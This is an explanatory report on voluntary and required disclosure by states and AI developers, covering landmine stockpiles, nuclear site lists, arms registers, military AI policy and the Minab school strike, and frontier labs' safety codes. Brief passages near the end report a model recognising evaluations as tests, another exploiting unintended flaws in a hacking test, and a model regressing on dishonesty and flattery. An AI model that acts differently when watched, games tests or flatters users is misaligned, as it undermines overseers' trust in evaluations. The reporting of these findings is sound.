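States that report voluntarily have been selective about which parts they fill in. Morocco's report for 2022 named nine mine-affected provinces. Its report for 2018 also named ten localities within them and blamed their contamination on "haphazard" mine-laying between 1975 and 1991 by the Polisario Front, the movement that seeks independence for Western Sahara, according to Mine Action Review's *Morocco Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). Morocco has also laid mines along its fortified line in the territory. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Morocco*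 quotes its statement that army engineers hold the plans for these mines and that its stored mines are used only for training, but gives no number of mines.

Western Sahara has also produced two voluntary reports, the latest in 2019, although it cannot join the treaty because it lacks official representation at the UN. Both sides in the dispute over the territory have an interest in appearing to be the responsible authority. That may explain Morocco's continued reporting better than any plan to join, since Morocco says it will not join until the dispute is settled.

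Sri Lanka's first report, in June 2005, was quite detailed in many areas but left out stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Transparency Measures (Article 7)* (2007). The country was not yet at peace after two decades of separatist insurgency. It did not join the treaty until December 2017.

Azerbaijan no longer files voluntary reports under the treaty but still publishes clearance results. Its mine action agency reported destroying 4,286 anti-personnel mines in 2024, according to Mine Action Review, which urges Azerbaijan to resume the reports. Azerbaijan has told the treaty's members that whichever state lays mines, especially on another's territory, should be responsible for clearing them. The clearance figures support that argument but don't cover the mines in Azerbaijan's own depots.

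In 2010 Mongolia told the treaty's members that it had 206,317 anti-personnel mines and would destroy 380 of them the following year. At that rate, destroying the whole stockpile would take more than five centuries. Mongolia had planned to amend its legislation so that it could release the stockpile figure, as part of a step-by-step approach to joining. This is the clearest case of an outsider disclosing something sensitive because it meant to become a member, though Mongolia still hasn't joined.

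Other outsiders have promised reports that did not arrive on time, or at all. Laos said in 2019 that it would file its second report in 2020. In June 2023 it blamed the pandemic for the delay and promised the report by the next year, and in June 2025 it again promised to file that year. Laos says it lacks staff and money, which is believable because it is poor and badly contaminated with unexploded cluster munitions. China said at a review conference in 2004 that it would report voluntarily, but the Monitor's 2021 list of voluntary reporters did not include it.

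Six of the ten states that reported voluntarily went on to join the treaty, but Cameroon, Gambia, Lithuania and Poland had already signed it when they filed and only had to ratify it. Latvia and Sri Lanka had not signed, so they are better evidence that a voluntary report shows a state is about to join. Lebanon and Tonga have both joined since mid-2025, and neither appears among the volunteers. Volunteering also did not guarantee that a state would report once it had to. Gambia filed voluntarily in 2002, but as of April 2007 its first compulsory report was more than three years late.

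### The largest stockpiles

Five states outside the Mine Ban Treaty hold most of the world's remaining anti-personnel mines, and none of them has filed a voluntary report. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributes 26.5 million mines to Russia, about 6 million to Pakistan, 4 to 5 million to India, fewer than 5 million to China and 3 million to the United States.

The figures for Pakistan and India are outside estimates. The other three come from remarks by officials. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, gave the Russian figure in November 2004, while parliament was considering an agreement that restricts landmines without banning them. A Pentagon spokesman said in June 2014 that the United States had just over 3 million. None of these remarks included a breakdown by type or a promise of updates. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since 2022,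 so the 2004 total is now a poor guide to what it has left.

China gave its figure in 2014 to the campaign's researchers, who had previously estimated the Chinese stockpile at 110 million mines. China did not explain how it reached the new number, and it may have counted each container of scatterable mines as one mine, even if the container held dozens. The campaign estimated in 1999 that all states outside the treaty together held about 160 million mines, and it now thinks they may hold fewer than 50 million. The correction for China is almost as large as the whole decline. Some of these states have certainly destroyed old mines, but much of the apparent disarmament may come from replacing a bad estimate of China's stockpile with an unverified figure.

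The United States has disclosed more about its policy on anti-personnel mines than about the mines themselves. In 2022 the Biden administration published a policy not to transfer them, except for destruction or clearance, and to destroy those it did not need to defend South Korea. In November and December 2024 it announced two transfers to Ukraine but did not disclose the types or quantities of mines. Before then, the campaign's researchers had not conclusively documented a single state-to-state transfer of such mines since they began publishing in 1999.

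South Korea's defence ministry used to answer campaigners' questions about the production of anti-personnel mines, telling them that no company in the country had made any from 2020 to 2023. When asked again in 2025, the ministry did not reply. By then a South Korean company had displayed a new artillery-delivered mine at an arms fair, and budget documents scheduled mass production for 2030 and 2031.

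A treaty member has occasionally disclosed an outsider's mines. Tajikistan declared that Russian forces held 18,200 mines on its soil, and as of 2007 it was the only member to have done so. Germany, Japan, Qatar and Britain considered American mines stored on their territory to be outside their jurisdiction and did not report them.

### How well members report

The treaty's own members have a poor record of filing their annual reports, although they are legally required to do so. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor calculates that 91 per cent filed in 2004, 70 per cent in 2005 and 45 per cent in 2021. These rates depend on the date of the count. According to the Monitor's *Mine Ban Treaty Transparency Reporting (Article 7)* (2019), only 35 per cent had filed by 21 May 2019, three weeks after the deadline, but the later series gives 53 per cent for that year. Goose's figures from 2006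 are lower than the Monitor's later ones for the same reason, though both show a steep fall after 2004.

A narrower count from late 2025 suggests that the problem persists. According to Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance* (2025), the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Niger, Nigeria and South Sudan all have mined land to clear but had not filed a report for 2024 by 1 November 2025. It also lists Ukraine as not having filed, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines quotes from a Ukrainian report for that year, so it can be hard to tell even which states have filed.

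Many of the members that failed to report for 2020 were small states such as Andorra, Nauru and Samoa, which probably had nothing new to declare. Reporting would have taken them almost no work, but they still did not do it. Even when disclosure is easy, a government evidently may not do it if no official is responsible for it and no one abroad is waiting for it.

The missing reports also matter less for stockpiles than the percentages suggest. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 members in November 2026, 157 of which report having no stockpiled anti-personnel mines. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles, years after their deadlines for destroying them. According to members' declarations, Greece has 261,347 mines and Ukraine has 3,364,433. No large state outside the treaty has published such exact figures for its own stockpile.

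Membership therefore seems to make a considerable difference. Just under half of the members filed reports in a bad year for reporting, compared with one in 31 outsiders for 2024. The treaty does not explain the whole gap, because governments that were comfortable with disclosure were also more likely to join. Required reports can also be false. Ukraine reported in April 2025 that it did not produce anti-personnel mines. Social media posts from Ukrainian groups pointed to mass production since at least that January, and Human Rights Watch now says that Ukraine has produced and used new mines in violation of the treaty.

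### The states that left the Mine Ban Treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland filed reports for 2020, though most members did not. Finland still gave an exact count in 2025, declaring 15,509 mines kept for training. All five had left the treaty by 30 April 2026, when their reports for 2025 would have been due.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' account of the withdrawals records no promise by any of the five states to keep reporting. All five could still report voluntarily, as Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did before they joined the treaty.

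The departing states have instead published their plans. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). If Poland bought them all, it would probably have the largest stockpile in the world after Russia's. Announcing these plans helps with deterrence, since a minefield deters an invader better if the invader expects it. But the plans don't replace a yearly count. In March 2025 the press reported that Poland wanted one million mines, and without annual reports it will be hard to tell how many it has bought.

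The governments also explained their decisions selectively. Finland completed a review of whether to leave in March 2025 but did not publish it. In Latvia and Estonia, the military's advice became public, and it conflicted with the governments' decisions. Latvia's armed forces concluded in January 2024 that the country should stay in, and the Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need for us to withdraw".

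Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow a member to withdraw during an armed conflict, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch regards the suspension as unlawful. On that view, Ukraine still owes its annual reports.

### Lists of nuclear sites

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities under a December 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement requires each side to send the other the latitude and longitude of its installations by 1 January every year. It covers reactors; plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or extract plutonium; and places that store significant quantities of radioactive material.

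India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations in January 1992 and have done so every year since. They continued after their nuclear tests in 1998 and the Kargil war in 1999, and they exchanged lists again in January 2026, eight months after they bombed each other's territory.

India and Pakistan give the coordinates of their nuclear sites to the rival most likely to use them for an attack. This makes sense because both countries would suffer if a strike released radioactive material, and because the rival probably knows about the large plants already. A government that has the list could not excuse an attack on a listed site as a mistake. Either side would also lose the other's list if it stopped sending its own.

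The weakness of the arrangement is that each side decides what to list and neither can inspect the other's sites. After the first exchange, each reportedly complained that the other had left out a uranium-enrichment plant. Such a complaint shows that the recipient had other sources of information but could not make the other side correct its list.

### Notices of missile tests

Governments warn others of a missile test mainly so that nobody mistakes it for an attack or sails into the area where it will land. More than 140 states have subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 set of political commitments. Subscribers announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance and make annual declarations about their programmes. China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea have not subscribed. India joined in 2016.

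Some of these outsiders give notice of missile launches under narrower agreements. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. Their agreement covers ballistic missiles launched from land or sea at targets on the surface, but not cruise missiles. China and Russia have had a notification agreement since 2009. These arrangements are reciprocal, and the notices reveal little, since a rival's radars or satellites would probably detect the launch anyway.

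A government that has not agreed to give notice of missile launches can choose whom to warn. In September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than four decades. The Pentagon confirmed it had received advance notice, but Japan's government said it had received only a maritime warning about falling space debris. North Korea has sometimes warned Japan before attempting a satellite launch, which it presents as a peaceful right, but it usually gives no warning of missile tests. It gave none before firing a missile over northern Japan in October 2022.

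Even a timely notice of a missile test contains little about the weapon. The danger zones announced to ships and aircraft suggest how far the missile may fly, but not how many warheads it is meant to carry. Because the notice is issued before the test, it also doesn't include the result.

### China's plutonium reports

Nine states with civilian plutonium programmes adopted a common set of guidelines in the late 1990s. They were China and the other four recognised nuclear powers, plus Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Each agreed to send the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a yearly statement on its plutonium, which the agency publishes. The statements list plutonium stored at reprocessing plants, which extract it from used reactor fuel, separately from plutonium being made into new fuel or already in it. States also estimate how much plutonium remains in their used fuel.

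The guidelines are not a treaty, and the IAEA does not audit the statements. China's statements showed whether its civilian plutonium stock was growing, and how fast. They leave out military plutonium, so even a complete set would not have shown how much material China had for warheads.

China's last report gives figures for the end of 2016, when its civilian reprocessing consisted of a pilot plant. It has since been building larger plants, along with fast reactors that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. China therefore stopped reporting at about the point when its reports would have become informative. It has offered little public explanation, so the timing may be a coincidence or the result of a bureaucratic lapse, but forgetfulness can hardly explain a gap of nearly ten years. The other powers' reports have not led China to resume its own, since it can read their figures whether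 or not it publishes.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after the Gulf War showed how many weapons Iraq had imported. Governments report their exports and imports of seven types of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles, for the previous calendar year. They may also report the weapons they already own and those they buy from domestic manufacturers, but many leave these out. A country with a large arms industry can therefore file an accurate report that omits most of its new weapons.

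Reporting to the Register is voluntary, so states that have refused binding rules can still take part. The United States, Russia and India have all filed returns, though they are outside the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires its members to report their arms transfers. Participation was highest around 2001, when more than 120 governments reported, and has since fallen a long way.

One advantage of the Register over a landmine report is that readers can compare two entries for the same delivery, because exporters and importers are both supposed to report it. If an importer files nothing, its purchases may still appear in the exporter's report. The two entries often differ, sometimes only because governments define a weapon or date a delivery differently.

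China stopped reporting to the Register for about a decade from the late 1990s, in protest at American returns that listed arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing objected to appearing in a UN document that seemed to treat Taiwan as a state, and it resumed reporting once the United States changed how it reported those sales. Neither the sensitivity of China's own data, which had not increased, nor a rival's secrecy would have predicted this.

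### Chemical weapons

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were the only states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention as of 2025, and none of them has published anything resembling a member's declaration. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it. The convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to declare any chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. Inspectors then check the declaration and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

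North Korea denies having chemical weapons. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that the North has between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in 2017 Malaysian investigators found that the nerve agent VX had killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport. Egypt has long refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention unless Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel says almost nothing, and Egypt's condition gives neither state a reason to disclose first. South Sudan is not suspected of having chemical weapons, and probably stays silent for the same reason that small member states miss their landmine reports, which is that their weak administrations have more urgent work.

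A state outside the landmine treaty can lawfully keep a large stockpile of mines, and many armies regard them as ordinary equipment. Using chemical weapons in war is illegal for every state, so a government that admitted to having a stockpile of them would be blamed for it without getting the credit that comes with joining the chemical weapons treaty. A state with no chemical weapons could safely say so, but North Korea also says it has none, and without inspectors the public cannot tell whether a denial is true.

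Syria stayed silent about its chemical weapons until it came under pressure. In July 2012, during its civil war, a foreign ministry spokesman said that it would use any chemical weapons only against foreign aggression. This amounted to admitting that it had them, but he gave no quantities. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Over the following years, inspectors found gaps in that declaration, which they could do only because Syria had become a member.

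## What do states disclose about military AI, where no treaty binds them?

Inspectors could find gaps in Syria's declaration because the chemical weapons treaty specified what Syria had to declare. No agreement does this for military AI, which ranges from software that sorts intelligence reports to weapons that select their own targets. The law of war applies to these systems, but it does not require governments to tell the public which ones they have. Most of what governments publish about military AI is therefore policy, with very little about the systems in use or their error rates.

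### Talks in Geneva and summit texts

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 members agreed to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations, as News'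 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, but a vote there cannot bind states that object.

Governments have also made non-binding promises. Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each produced a text for states to endorse. The United States launched a separate "political declaration" in 2023, which lists promises but does not disclose what military AI states have.

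| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 | Yes | No | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 signed its declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others signed later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states among them. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration, although at least one of them had endorsed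 each of the two earlier texts.

The refusals came with little explanation. When China declined the Seoul text, its foreign ministry said it remained open to working with others but did not name any passage it objected to. American reasons are easier to infer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some US defence leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Donald Trump complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" on military AI.

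These are reasons to avoid binding limits, but the A Coruña text set none. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, called for testing and training, and asked states to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". A government could endorse the text and share nothing. Britain and Pakistan both endorsed it, and neither publishes a complete list of the AI systems its forces use. Refusing to endorse the text therefore signals a government's attitude to restraint more than it changes what the public learns.

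### Published policies

The United States has published more of its rules on autonomous weapons than most military powers. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban them. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

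Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive was deliberately flexible, because the right level of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is sensible in a rule that has to cover both a ship's defences against incoming missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles, but nobody can tell from the wording how much human judgment a particular weapon gets. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports that it has deployed any. The Pentagon has never directly stated that it has no such weapons.

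Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters. Arizona senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive had appeared publicly by early December.

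The Pentagon did finish another revision, approving new doctrine in April 2026 on how the armed forces choose targets, but it did not publish the document. The doctrine is not classified, yet the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters obtained the new one. Their account, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement can be accurate alongside a chapter about the future, because it describes current practice, but a reader who had only the statement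 would not know that the planners expected that practice to change.

Reorganisations get more publicity. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September 2026. Its timetable became public through a leaked memo. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning operations.

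Other governments mostly explain themselves in position papers for the UN, which set out what they think the law should be but can reveal little about what weapons they have. China, for instance, has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its papers define these by features that include being impossible to stop once started and learning in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can support the ban without disclosing or giving up anything it is likely to own. Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, which it can do without describing its weapons.

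### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. They do not have to publish the result or even announce that a review took place.

A few governments have described how they review weapons. Britain published a pamphlet on its process in 2016, and Australia submitted a paper on its own to the Geneva talks in 2018. Such papers cover who takes part and which legal questions reviewers ask, but not whether a given drone passed.

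The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require similar reviews. In September 2026 Hegseth told the armed forces that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a net-firing gun but not software that decides what counts as a hostile drone. Unless the reviews are published, outsiders cannot tell which kind of weapon the lawyers are approving that quickly.

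### What governments almost never publish

Even a full list of a country's AI weapons would not fully show how autonomous they are, because that can depend on their settings and orders. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can find and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack. The same aircraft could thus fall into different categories under the Pentagon's directive, depending on how its owner used it. Warheads and landmines do not present this difficulty. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

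Error rates are even rarer. One of the few published figures is for Maven, an American system that gathers intelligence and helps staff choose targets. It correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, according to Defense Department data in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which objects the testers used, what the weather was, and how well human analysts did on the same images.

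Auditors have found gaps in practice that nobody could have learned about from the Pentagon's 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The survey covered six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2021. Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the survey shows that these gaps exist but not how common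 they are.

States guard nuclear command more closely than any other military use of AI. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar promises, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision. Russia has made no equivalent pledge. None of these governments publishes which parts of its warning and command systems use AI, and the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026) notes a high level of secrecy in all the nuclear-armed states. This matters because software could shape a decision that a human formally makes. A president with minutes to respond to a warning depends on how the sensor data was sorted, which a promise of human control does not disclose.

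### The case for secrecy and the case against

Governments usually justify secrecy by arguing that more transparency means less security. SIPRI finds that many states are increasingly unwilling to accept transparency measures because they believe these could give adversaries an advantage.

The argument for secrecy is strong for some facts about AI. An army that learned when an enemy's targeting software fails could try to reproduce those conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. A detailed table of error rates would show the other side which camouflage worked best.

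Critics mostly ask for less than that. Human Rights Watch (2023), writing with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit the waivers that exempt weapons from them. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. An enemy would learn almost nothing about how to defeat a weapon from a yearly count of reviews and waivers. The case for keeping unclassified targeting doctrine secret is also weak.

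The congressional auditors could find departures from the 2021 principles only because the Pentagon had written those principles down, so critics go slightly too far when they complain more broadly that policy documents alone reveal nothing about use. But the auditors needed access to officials to make the comparison, and most countries have no similar body that publishes its findings on military AI.

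Disclosure also depends on which systems the policies cover. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, and Maven is software that helps people decide where to aim them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current definition, a military could comply fully with its autonomous weapons policy and disclose nothing about the AI that produced its target list.

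### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, and American intelligence still listed the site as military. US Central Command, which conducted the strike, used Maven, a system made by Palantir, to prepare its targets. Military Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

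In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school in Minab as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process large amounts of information and that humans make the final decisions about what to strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). His statement describes the general procedure but does not answer either question about Minab.

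Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. On 14 July, Trump told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later said some of its staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation and declined to comment further, although the officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

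Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). His uncertainty is believable because Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, which also means that Anthropic could not supply the facts that the Pentagon was withholding. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in open conflict. The day before the strike, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).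 Anthropic had insisted that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

Most of what the public knows about the AI at Minab comes from anonymous officials. They told reporters that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. With Maven, work that used to take staff hours took several minutes. Some staff expected it to flag stale intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

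Former military officials had argued in March that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike, because people had supplied the old data. The later account is compatible with that but suggests that the software also mattered, since staff may have checked less carefully because they trusted it. The Pentagon has released no record of what Maven displayed about the school or how long anyone looked at it, which would be the best evidence. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but the public knows of this, too, only from an unnamed source.

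Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab strike by 26 November 2026, almost nine months later. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks. Fear of helping Iran does not explain the delay over Minab very well, because Iran knows what the missiles hit and the Pentagon could describe the sequence of errors without revealing its intelligence sources.

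## What do AI developers that decline safety codes publish?

The companies that build the most capable AI models work under more rules and promises than the Pentagon did in the Minab case, where no rule required it to publish its findings. Since 2024, governments have offered these companies voluntary codes on testing and disclosure, and the European Union and a few American states have passed laws that apply whether or not a company has signed a code. A developer that refuses a code may still publish a good deal, either because a law requires it or because the developer sees some advantage in it.

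### Who has signed what

Meta did not sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's list of full signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three of China's leading developers.

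Some of these developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Meta, xAI and Zhipu (a Beijing developer now called Z.ai) signed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not, though DeepSeek and Alibaba signed general safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance drew up in December 2024.

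Meta has signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission lists it among the roughly 190 organisations that had joined by the end of July 2026. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) writes on the company's behalf that people need help identifying realistic AI-generated media, but warns that too many different labels would overwhelm them. Meta had announced its own approach to labelling in February 2024, so the code fitted its existing practice. Labelling a picture as AI-generated does not disclose how Meta trained the model or what dangers the company found in it.

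### Why Meta and xAI refused

When Meta declined to sign the EU's general-purpose AI code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI said that part of the Act and the code promoted safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported.

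Neither company objected in these statements to publishing safety test results. xAI's later conduct was consistent with its complaint. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the summaries would expose trade secrets. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not publicly given a comparable explanation for staying out.

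Developers that refuse to sign the EU code of practice give up legal certainty, as well as the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that signatories could expect, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. But the American government had accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so Meta risked little at home by refusing.

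Signatories also have to publish little, because most of the disclosure the code adds goes to regulators. Under the safety chapter, a signatory sends its safety framework and a report on each high-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. It has to publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The standard form in the transparency chapter is meant for regulators and for businesses that build on the model.

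### Meta

Meta publishes more than any other company that has stayed outside all or part of the EU code. It released its first safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul, and a stricter one in April 2026, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* then applied the new framework to the Muse Spark model. Meta tested whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether people might lose control of it. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, also examined Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. Meta reported this finding even though it gives readers a reason to trust Meta's own results less, because a model that recognises a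 test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

In a report dated 9 July, Meta (2026) disclosed that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. The company released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

Meta released its latest flagship model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October 2026 with a system card, which Meta calls a model card. In it, Meta says that without safeguards it could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta assessed these risks in the stronger of the model's two versions, Muse Wonder Full, and added safety training and automatic filters before release.

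Some of the card is detailed. In a hacking test called ExploitGym, a model has to retrieve hidden "flags" by exploiting a particular software flaw. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »* reports that Muse Wonder Full retrieved 92 flags, but Meta checked how and found that the model had used the intended flaw in only 21 cases and other flaws in the remaining 71. A reader could have learned little from the total alone about what the test had measured.

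Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) promised a full report with additional safety evaluations "soon". The report had apparently not appeared by early December, nearly eight weeks after developers could start using the model. A safety report published after release can still inform researchers and regulators, but it comes too late for outsiders to question the decision to release.

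Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, criticised Meta's framework for leaving thresholds undisclosed and giving the company's board no power over releases. They also found that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened an earlier commitment to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

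### xAI

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version that May, and released it in August. The system card for Grok 4 also arrived in August, about six weeks after the model. By November the company was quicker, and its card for Grok 4.1 admitted that the new model did worse than Grok 4 on tests of dishonesty and flattery. Few companies volunteer that a product has got worse.

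The Future of Life Institute's reviewers nonetheless found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on how well its models can carry out AI research. They also found no procedure connecting the danger thresholds in xAI's framework to the company's decisions about release.

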